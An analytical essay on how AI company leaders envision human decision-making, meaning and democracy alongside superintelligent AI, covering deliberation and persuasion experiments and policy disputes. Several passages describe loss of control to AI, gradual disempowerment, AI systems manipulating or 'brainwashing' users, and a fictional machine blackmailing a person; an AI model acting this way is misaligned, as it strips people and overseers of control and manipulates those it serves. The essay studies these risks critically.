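# Human Agency, Meaning and Democracy in AI Developers' Visions of the Future

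## The essays and the question

Since 2024, the leaders of the main AI companies have described in essays, talks and interviews what life should look like once AI surpasses people at most tasks. They discuss poverty, war, forms of government, the end of most diseases, and how people would get an income and spend their days. They expect AI to produce enormous wealth and knowledge if things go well, but they are less clear about who would make the decisions by then.

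Do people keep making decisions, or do they mainly receive the benefits AI produces? A decision-maker here is someone who sets goals or can approve, refuse or reverse what AI does. A beneficiary is someone who receives the benefits without a say in how AI produces them. Someone cured of cancer by an AI-designed drug could be either.

Four authors have shaped the discussion. Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Mustafa Suleyman heads Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models. Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind until the summer of 2026 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

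On August 5, 2026, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running Google DeepMind, and Hassabis continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the change as formalising a move away from daily management that had already begun. Hassabis now has more time for the large questions but less direct control over what Google builds.

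### The main texts

In order of date:

- September 2024. Altman posted "The Intelligence Age" on his blog and suggested that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, a line that Lockwood, in *The Intelligence Age*, a page of notes on the post, found "a bit lofty".
- October 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described what AI could do for health, poverty, government and work within five to ten years if everything went right.
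- June 2025. Superintelligence was close, people would adapt, and access to it should be cheap and widespread, wrote Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*.
- November 2025. Suleyman announced that Microsoft AI would aim for "humanist superintelligence", by which he means very capable AI that stays limited, controllable and in the service of people.
- January 2026. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, turned to the risks that lie between the present and the world of his 2024 essay.
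- February 2026. Hassabis told *Fortune* that a "new golden era of discovery" lay beyond a shakeout of ten or fifteen years, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reported.
- April 2026. OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", thirteen pages of proposals that include a call for a democratic process to guide the transition, according to a summary, BestHub's *Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is Near*.
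- June 2026. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that AI was advancing far faster than legislatures could act, and that the modest measures his company had so far supported were no longer enough.
- September 2026. Amodei proposed that AI companies slow their most advanced research, a warning that a Bloomberg columnist, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, judged inadequate.
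- September 2026. Suleyman wrote that AI systems are not conscious and that nobody should train them to act as if they were, with Anthropic as his main target, as Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reported.
- November 2026. Suleyman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari discussed whether far greater intelligence would help people to understand themselves, in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a conversation that Microsoft published.
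- November 30, 2026. Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

### Powerful AI, AGI and superintelligence

Three terms recur in these texts, and their meanings vary from author to author. Amodei's "powerful AI" is the most precisely defined. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can do. It works alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. It runs as millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In June 2026 he thought it likely to arrive if the trends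 of the past decade held for another year or two.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an older and looser term for AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work. The companies define it differently, and some of their leaders have tired of it. Amodei complained in a footnote that it had gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". Altman has called it "not a super useful term", according to Lockwood, who collects such statements. TechRadar noted that OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles mentions AGI only in passing. Hassabis still uses the term, and told his staff in August that he felt AGI was "close at hand".

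Superintelligence is AI that is more capable still, far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. The borders between the three are blurry, which matters when comparing forecasts. Lockwood lists Amodei's "as early as 2026" as a date for superintelligence, although Amodei was writing about powerful AI. Lockwood places this date beside Hassabis's forecast that AGI would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035. Part of the gap between the dates may come from the different definitions.

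By late 2026 AI already had some of the properties on Amodei's list. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September and was speeding up work on the next model, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that Anthropic had also made a breakthrough on a "Holy Grail" problem in mathematics. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told Axios that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their companies could safely release some internal models. A programmer at such a company already faces a small version of the question, because the model writes most of the code while the person decides what to build and whether to accept the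 result.

### A quarrel about control

The dispute became public in the last week of November 2026. Mills reported for Axios that a common view inside Anthropic favoured handing some decisions to superintelligent AI, and that executives elsewhere objected. One of them, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, responded to the mathematical breakthrough by warning against a "handover" of society to AI.

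Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He thought Axios had conflated letting AI govern with letting it carry out a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called the first "a terrible idea" and described his view of the second as "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

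Altman had used nearly the same words earlier that month at a *New York Times* conference, where he called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Suleyman had spent part of September attacking the way Anthropic trains Claude, but now sided with Amodei against executives who repeat slogans about human control.

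Three of the four authors publicly agree that people should stay in control. Amodei complained that the phrase had become "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" that did not change what anyone was building. His complaint is fair, but it also applies to his own statements. "Control" covers several powers, which can belong to different people or to nobody.

### Five roles

A person can have any of five roles in work that involves AI:

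- setting the goals, which means choosing what the work is for
- approving or vetoing, which means being able to allow, refuse, stop or reverse a step
- doing the work
- owning the assets, such as companies, data centres, patents or a share in a fund that holds them
- receiving the benefits, whether medicine, income or free time

Anyone who sets goals or holds a veto is a decision-maker, and anyone who only receives the benefits is a beneficiary. Owners are harder to place, because some shares come with votes and others bring only a payment. Workers are also hard to place, because an employee with no formal say may still have some power by being able to refuse to work.

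A new Alzheimer's drug developed with AI would involve people in five different roles. Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs the experiments and either runs them through laboratory robots or tells people which ones to run, as a senior scientist instructs graduate students. A technician in that laboratory would do part of the work but set none of the goals. The company's board would choose Alzheimer's over malaria, perhaps with little idea of how the drug works. The regulator could keep the drug off the market but could not order anyone to invent a better one. A pensioner whose fund holds the company's shares would own a small part of the patent, probably without knowing it. The patient would benefit and could refuse the pill, but would have no say in which disease came first. Someone in a poor country may have none of these roles for years, since Amodei guesses that perhaps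 half of the health gains would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

AI could also take over choosing which disease to work on, or judging whether the trial data are good enough, and the patient would still get the same drug. A forecast of cures can therefore be entirely right without indicating whether people or AI will make these decisions.

The same division helps clarify what Suleyman and Altman propose. Suleyman wants AI systems to "accomplish goals set by humans", in a passage that Battelle (2026) quotes with approval in *On Suleyman's Conjecture*. That reserves goal-setting for people, but the humans could be a customer, a government or Microsoft. Altman ended *The Gentle Singularity* by asking for user freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on", as TechRadar quoted him. Here individuals set the goals and some collective body holds the veto, but he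 did not say which body.

OpenAI's text of November 30 concerns a veto over the development of AI itself. Altman and Brockman want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described this as a wish for AI labs to agree on the limits. If only the labs made that agreement, the companies would hold the veto. The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, was harsher and called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

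### Reading the essays as evidence

All these texts are statements of intent by people with a commercial interest in how readers respond. Amodei raised this problem himself near the start of his 2024 essay, when he explained why he and Anthropic had said so little about the good that AI could do. He wrote that AI companies that dwell on the benefits "can come off like propagandists" or seem to be distracting people from the dangers. He also thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a financial expression for promoting what one already owns. And he disliked hearing company leaders describe the world after AGI as though they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He wrote the essay anyway because he thought people need hope as well as fear.

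The interest is easy to document. A photograph in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to 'surrender' to AI* (2026) shows Amodei at the Nasdaq opening bell for Anthropic's stock-market debut on November 19, 2026. He published his post about free will six days later. In his August message, Hassabis wrote that AI should "prove its unequivocal value to the world" by helping to cure diseases such as cancer, and two paragraphs later he assured his staff that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here". He also runs a company that would profit from the cures. Investors were plainly paying attention, since Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Nobody can tell how much of the fall was about Hassabis, because Google announced its chief scientist's departure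 at the same time.

Altman has received the harshest criticism. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people read *The Gentle Singularity*, and describes many of his statements as closer to "hustles" or "pitches" than to serious thought about the future. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, by a commentator who favours faster technological growth, also calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" but treats the essay as a serious attempt to inform as well as persuade. The second reading seems fairer, and it also fits the other three authors. The companies have also become publishers. OpenAI began a series called *Intelligence Age* in August 2026, and Microsoft hosts *The Humanist Review* on a site whose menu links to Azure, Copilot and Xbox.

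The essays deserve caution as forecasts, and Amodei expected his list of medical advances to be wrong in the details. They are better evidence of what their authors want, or want others to think they want. They are public and dated, so anyone can compare them with what the companies later do. Admissions that don't help sales probably deserve the most weight. For example, Amodei concedes that he lacks clear answers about work and meaning, and that he sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to inherently favour democracy.

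The beliefs of people inside a company are a separate matter. Mills mentions an old Anthropic product slide, which came to light in a lawsuit and summed up the future the company hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide may have been half a joke, and it cannot outweigh years of public argument for democratic oversight. But Mills also had sources who described the wish to hand over authority as a consensus among some of the staff. Anthropic answered that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by the report.

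## Amodei on AI and liberal democracy

Amodei's main statement on democracy is "Peace and governance", the fourth part of *Machines of Loving Grace*. After imagining that AI has defeated most diseases and greatly reduced poverty, Amodei asks whether people would then be safe from one another. He is less confident about this than about medicine. Better biology helps nearly everyone, but AI can help either side in a conflict, and it seems particularly useful for propaganda and surveillance, which dictators rely on. So he expects AI to favour democracy only if people fight for it. His plan is for democracies to get ahead of autocracies first, and for AI then to make all countries freer, including democracies.

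### The entente strategy

Amodei calls the plan the "entente strategy", after the title of a paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of AI chips, builds larger models quickly, and denies chips and chip-making equipment to its adversaries. That should give it a lead in powerful AI, even if only for a while. The coalition uses part of this lead to gain military superiority. It also offers to share the benefits of AI with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy, much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s under "Atoms for Peace". As more countries accept, those that refuse become isolated, until they too are better off giving up the contest and taking the benefits. The strategy could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union fell, when many people thought that liberal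 democracy had won for good.

Only a few people, in the coalition's governments and the companies that build its AI, would be decision-makers at this stage. Amodei says these governments and companies must cooperate closely. Voters in member countries would have whatever influence elections give them. People elsewhere would be close to pure beneficiaries. Their governments could refuse the offer, but would then face what Amodei calls "a superior foe".

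Amodei is more careful about self-rule elsewhere in the essay. He imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" helping poor countries to grow by 10% a year, as several East Asian economies did in the late twentieth century, and wonders how governments could adopt them without losing the right to run their own affairs. He doubts that any government will or should hand its whole economic policy to an AI. He also worries that the people who most need help with their decisions may be the ones who refuse the benefits of AI altogether. He hopes people will rarely refuse, but he thinks it would be wrong to coerce those who do.

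Max Tegmark, a physicist whose group at MIT studies AI safety, attacked the entente in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), within weeks of Amodei proposing it. He calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and then it hardly matters who built it. He also argues that a Western sprint would all but guarantee a Chinese one, and that both would cut corners on safety. If he is right, the entente would leave no human decision-makers in Washington or Beijing.

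Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards, as they do with drugs and aircraft, while AGI would have to wait until its makers could show, with numbers, that it was controllable. He expects China and the United States each to adopt such standards out of self-interest. One reader replied under the post that this amounted to little more than "build AI safely", since Tegmark had defined tool AI as controllable. Another pointed out that a perfectly controllable assistant could help somebody build an uncontrollable AI. A third thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control or permanent dictatorship is more likely. That seems right, because someone who fears dictatorship more will accept a race that Tegmark considers insane.

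Amodei's own answer, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and that if all democracies held back, autocracies would carry on, because nobody can enforce an agreement. He proposes denying autocracies chips for a few years and using the time gained to build AI more carefully. This proposal and his September call for a slowdown suggest that the entente need not mean developing AI as fast as possible. But he answers Tegmark's point about China less well, since a government that expects permanent military inferiority has a strong reason to race harder.

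### Freer countries, and better courts and services

If the coalition gets its lead, Amodei expects AI to weaken autocracies from within, partly because people who are healthier, better educated and less afraid tend to give authoritarian leaders less support. He also expects AI to undermine autocracies' control of information. Repressive governments survive by keeping people from finding out how many others also want them gone. Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, has written about ways to overcome this, and Amodei imagines a superhuman AI version of him in everyone's pocket. The dissidents would be decision-makers in the full sense, because they would choose the goal and do the work while the AI advised them. But they would depend on a foreign supplier, since the democracies would provide the AI over channels that dictators cannot block.

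Amodei then asks how democracies could improve, beginning with the courts. Laws contain phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which judges have to interpret, sometimes with bias. Ordinary software can't apply such phrases, but AI might be able to, because it can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". Amodei would have AI at least advise judges, though not replace them, and researchers would inspect it for hidden bias in ways that are impossible with a person. Similar tools could monitor courts and police for violations of basic rights. Judges would still formally make the decisions, but they would have to explain why they depart from advice with a reputation for impartiality, and probably wouldn't have to explain why they follow it.

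For public services, Amodei wants an AI that knows the rules on taxes, health benefits and social security, gets each person everything the law entitles them to, and explains it in plain terms. People are mainly beneficiaries here, since the legislature has already decided what they are owed. But they also gain some agency, because someone who understands why an office turned them down is better able to contest the decision.

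His remaining proposal, which gives ordinary people the largest role of the three, is for AI to gather citizens' opinions and help them find common ground. He mentions early work by the Computational Democracy Project, including collaborations with Anthropic. Amodei admits that all these ideas are "somewhat vague" and perhaps "unrealistically utopian", though researchers have at least tested the one about common ground.

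### Experiments on finding common ground

The best-known experiment appeared in *Science* in the same month as Amodei's essay. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

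The machine mediates between people by taking each person's views privately. About five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice count of these predicted votes selects the top few. The participants then rank the selected statements themselves, write criticisms of the winner, and vote again on revised versions.

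To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, who received training and a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%, a modest margin. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers corrected for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summed up the opinions or whether they included the minority view. The machine ran on a version of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so a current model would probably do better.

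The criticisms made a larger difference. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked what they had worked on, the researchers compared a version of the machine that was given the criticisms with one that was not. Participants ranked the statements from the informed version higher. Groups also ended up less divided than they began, which did not happen when people just read each other's opinions. In total, 5,734 UK residents took part, and the results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the country's population.

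People in these experiments supplied the opinions, voted and objected, much as Amodei would like, but no law depended on the outcome and they didn't choose how the machine weighed their opinions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, treat the weighting rule as something designers can adjust. An earlier system tried several rules, from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. The Habermas Machine at first gave minorities weight in proportion to their numbers, then gave them more once it had processed the criticisms. How much a minority should count is a political decision, and here researchers at an AI company made it. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, saw a similar problem in a programme for public input that OpenAI funded in 2023. Its ten teams shared several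 unspoken assumptions, and the review encourages forms of participation that might come from outside the tech industry.

AI mediation does have the advantage of speed. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new rules won wide praise but took 20 years to produce. Public deliberation usually has to limit either participation or discussion. Elections include everyone but involve little discussion, while citizens' assemblies discuss at length but include few people. An AI mediator that can handle thousands of opinions might ease that trade-off.

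Critics doubt that deliberation should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want discussion to aim at consensus, and that a machine built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post for Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democracy. Participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure write to the machine and never talk to one another, so they may reach agreement without the experience of persuading anyone.

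Later designs vary widely in how much they leave to people. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that human attention remains the bottleneck, because citizens must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It explores handing the deliberation to AI representatives. Far more people could then take part, but in a weaker sense, since each citizen's AI would do the arguing. An older trial by Argyle, Bail and colleagues, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), left much more to people. Its assistant suggested wording during online political arguments, and the user could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. When one person had the assistant, the other reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents speak. Participants' policy views did not change, which is probably what most people would want from a mediator.

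### Experiments on persuasion

An AI that can write statements people accept can also write arguments that change their minds. Christopher Summerfield, who helped build the Habermas Machine, also worked on *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

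The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and earned more money the more they persuaded. They shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Forty-three debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

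When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters did fall to zero. Without those limits, the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost at once, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information an AI can supply, and only a little, if at all, from cleverer rhetoric. If the claims are true, that is partly good news, since people ought to change their minds when they learn something. One possible remedy is for a legislature to limit how fast and how much campaign bots may write, though such a limit could be hard to enforce.

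AI can influence what people do as well as what they think. It raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. These were text conversations that people had agreed to have, and an ordinary voter can close the chat window. Even so, the results make Amodei's hopes for free information look more fragile. The AI that helps a Serbian dissident could help a ministry of propaganda just as much. His plan for autocracies depends on democracies having better AI and on dictators being unable to block it, but those conditions don't determine which party or company within a democracy gets to use the most persuasive model.

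### Abuse by democracies and by companies

By January 2026 Amodei himself was more worried about this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns that a personal AI that had known someone for years could, in effect, brainwash them. He adds three other tools of repression: swarms of autonomous armed drones, surveillance that reads every message, and a "virtual Bismarck" that advises rulers on strategy. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, but puts democracies that are competitive in AI second, ahead of undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies come fourth, which he finds "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one.

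Amodei fears democracies because a government with AI needs far fewer people to carry out repression. Repression has always needed many soldiers, police officers and clerks, and some of them refuse inhumane orders. Their refusal works as an informal veto, which AI weakens in every country. He makes a related point about workers, arguing that democracy ultimately rests on their economic leverage.

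Amodei proposes using AI for national defence in every way except those that would make democracies more like their adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He finds autonomous weapons and AI strategists harder to judge because a country like Ukraine may need them, and his main fear is that they would leave too few "fingers on the button". The magazine Current Affairs criticised him for still holding a childlike, "Manichean" view of democracies locked in battle with autocracies, which it said leads straight to an arms race. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay "entirely consistent" with what Amodei had said before. His views on China certainly are consistent, but in 2024 he mostly wanted democracies to win, and by 2026 he also wanted to limit how they used AI.

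*Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, contains the most specific proposals. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to be accountable to courts, legislatures and senior officers. This could mean giving a legal review panel or the judiciary an "off switch", training the weapons to respond to legitimate authority, or both. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including by the police, and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for analysis. Anyone facing a government's legal or regulatory action would have a right to advice from an AI at least as good as the one the government may use in that case.

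Together these would give judges a larger role than Amodei gave them in 2024, when AI was to help them with their decisions. They would now have a real veto over the AI, and the executive could not easily dismiss them. But at the start of the same essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's ponderous talking tree. Courts are slow too, and a drone army could carry out its orders before a hearing began. Training the weapons to recognise an unlawful order would help with speed, but then the AI would be judging whether an order was lawful. The right to AI advice is more modest and looks easier to implement. It would protect citizens' ability to contest a decision, though the same few companies might well supply the AI to both sides.

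Amodei writes that neither AI companies nor governments can safely be "fully entrusted" with AI. He wants independent testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the others. The government could block a model that failed, under rules that guard against political favouritism. He also wants companies to divide power internally more than private firms usually do. One example he gives is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, not elected by the public, that is meant to hold the company to its mission.

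The entente also changed. In 2024, its conditions applied mainly to countries that wanted to join. In the June version, all members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those above, and each would keep full authority over its own affairs.

### Anthropic and the US government

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives some idea of how far the company acts on these views. Early in the year it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for armed drones that choose and kill targets without human input. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its work with other defence contractors. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million and said it would go to court.

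The refusal closely fits the January essay and was expensive, so it is the best evidence that Amodei means what he writes about abuse by democracies. It also shows how far the United States was from the arrangement he describes, since a private company held the veto and no court or legislature had given it that power.

In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, but under a law that listed the grounds for blocking them and protected companies from arbitrary decisions.

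The draft law that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essays. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In June Amodei had suggested that models should be tested by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, but the draft did not require evaluators to have a licence. He had also suggested that the government should have the power to block models with "unacceptable risks", whereas the draft required it to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic had supported AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The company said that the wording on state laws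 was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Involving a court can be justified, especially for a company that the executive had just punished. But few dangers can be proved imminent before a model is released, so the draft would have left developers with most of the practical veto. Strict rules also carry a risk. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, warned that high compliance costs and vague safety standards favour established companies, and so can worsen the concentration of power that Amodei fears. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, wants legislators to add expiry dates to their laws and collect evidence on whether those laws work.

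### The Culture and the poem

Amodei draws partly on fiction to describe a good future society, and his choices are awkward for someone who wants people to stay in charge. Near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says the Culture, the rich and tolerant civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, has principles "not unlike" his own. In one of them, *The Player of Games*, a citizen of the Culture defeats the emperor of a cruel empire at the game that decides who rules there. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are a winning strategy.

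But in the Culture, vastly intelligent machines called Minds manage the ships and habitats and plan most dealings with other civilisations. In the novel that Amodei cites, for example, a drone blackmails the player into making the journey. He chooses all his own moves in the game but has no say in its purpose, and he learns only at the end that the Culture sent him to bring down the empire.

In Amodei's defence, he borrows the Culture's values but not its form of government. He names fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy, and thinks they lead towards democracy and the rule of law. Banks also let any citizen of the Culture call a referendum. And Amodei ruled out government by AI in his reply to Axios in November 2026. But he lacks an example, even a fictional one, of a society that people still run when AI is far more capable than they are.

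The title raises the same difficulty. It comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, which ends with people free of their labours, back among the animals, and "all watched over by machines of loving grace". The commentator Richard D. North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay*, wondered whether Amodei meant the title as light irony or had revealed a "deep dreaminess". Readers have long disagreed about whether Brautigan was serious. Amodei links to the poem in his first footnote but doesn't say how he reads it.

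The people in the poem are only beneficiaries. In January 2026, Amodei described a darker version of their life, in which an AI watches people's every move and tells them what to do and say. Their lives would be "good" (the quotation marks are his), but they would have no freedom or pride in what they had done. He thinks this could happen through ordinary business, with everyone's nominal consent. If it did, a judge with an off switch would have no unlawful order to stop.

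## Altman's changing account of the human role

Altman writes shorter texts than Amodei and publishes them more often, so changes in his views are easier to see. In 2021 he mainly wanted people to own a share of what AI earns. By early 2025 he wanted them to direct AI, and at the end of 2026 he wanted humanity to limit how capable AI becomes. Part of this shift is a change of emphasis, since some ideas he published in 2026 go back at least to 2023.

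### From shareholders to managers

In "Moore's Law for Everything" (March 2021), Altman expected software to take over more and more of people's work, which would shift power from labour to capital. He proposed a national fund that would pay every adult a yearly sum in cash and company shares. This plan cast most people as beneficiaries. They could spend the money as they liked, but Altman treated the shares as a stake in the country's growth and said little about shareholders steering the companies.

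Altman gave people more to do in "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024). Everyone would have "a personal AI team, full of virtual experts in different areas", and he had no fear that people would run out of things to do. Someone with such a team would set goals and judge results, like a manager. He also warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would become mostly a tool for the rich. The number of people who could have this managerial role would then depend on how many data centres companies build. That conclusion serves OpenAI's interests, though it may well be true.

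"Three Observations" (February 2025) contains Altman's most individualistic account of the human role. "Agency, willfulness, and determination will likely be extremely valuable", he wrote, and AI would amplify them more than any earlier tool had. He also suggested a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth. He pictured an AI agent as a fairly junior colleague who needs a lot of supervision, and asked readers to imagine a million of them. But these agents need supervision partly because they aren't very good yet, so this reason for keeping people involved weakens as models improve.

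Altman took a calmer view four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*. He predicted that people in the 2030s would still "love their families, express their creativity, play games, and swim in lakes". Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but people would find new things to do and want, as they did after the industrial revolution. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs are fake, and he hopes that jobs a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them. He expects such jobs to exist because he thinks people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines.

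People in this essay mostly adapt. They also make decisions, but collectively and rather late. In Altman's plan, developers must first solve the alignment problem, by which he means getting AI to act on what "we collectively really want over the long-term". Everyone then concentrates on making superintelligence cheap and widespread.

### Mowshowitz's objections to the 2025 essay

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, an almost line-by-line response to Altman, Mowshowitz (2025) pointed out that people in 1000 BCE also loved their families and swam in lakes. He argued that Altman's reassurance that people will still do these things therefore amounts to little more than a promise that they will be alive.

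Mowshowitz's main objection is that people could not adapt to superintelligence by finding new work, because it would do the new work as well. Earlier machines were tools that left plenty for people to do. He compares this with chess, where people first beat computers and then computers beat people. For a short while a person and a computer together could beat either alone, until the person no longer added anything. He thinks medical diagnosis is already going the same way, with doctors arguably making results worse when they overrule the AI. If he is right, people will hold the managerial role described in "The Intelligence Age" only temporarily.

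Chess also partly supports Altman's argument that people care about other people. They still play it and watch others play, even though any phone could beat the champion. Mowshowitz accepts that some activities only count when a human does them. But a chess player decides only what happens on the board, so people could live pleasantly in a world full of such activities and still decide very little. Altman's argument therefore answers concerns about jobs reasonably well, but it is a poor answer to concerns about power.

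Mowshowitz also thinks the two-step plan contradicts itself. He asks how individual users can have the freedom Altman promises them if every AI acts on what humanity collectively wants. He also asks what prevents gradual disempowerment if everyone has a superintelligence. In gradual disempowerment, people gradually lose influence as they hand more and more to AI to keep up with one another. The first problem looks solvable, since legal systems already combine individual freedom with collective rules, but Altman's own example shows how hard it could be. He calls social media feeds misaligned because they exploit short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. An AI that served people's long-term preferences would sometimes have to refuse what they ask for now, and somebody would have to decide how often. Disempowerment is a harder problem, and Altman did not address it in 2025.

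Mowshowitz offers a defence of Altman, which is that waiting makes sense because society cannot yet afford the policies that a much richer world could, and anyone who names painful trade-offs early will be attacked for it. He then objects that waiting is only safe if people will still have the power to insist on a social contract later, because otherwise they would depend on the goodwill of a rich elite.

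### Deciding what is worth doing

In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) went further on power than in the 2025 essay. He wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI wants the latter. He added that access isn't enough for this, because "key decisions about AI" should come from democratic processes and not only from AI labs. OpenAI published a policy paper with more specific proposals the same month.

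Under the heading of adaptability, Altman also wrote that he could imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning that the company might restrict what people can do with AI in order to protect society. That is a reasonable position, but OpenAI itself would probably make that decision.

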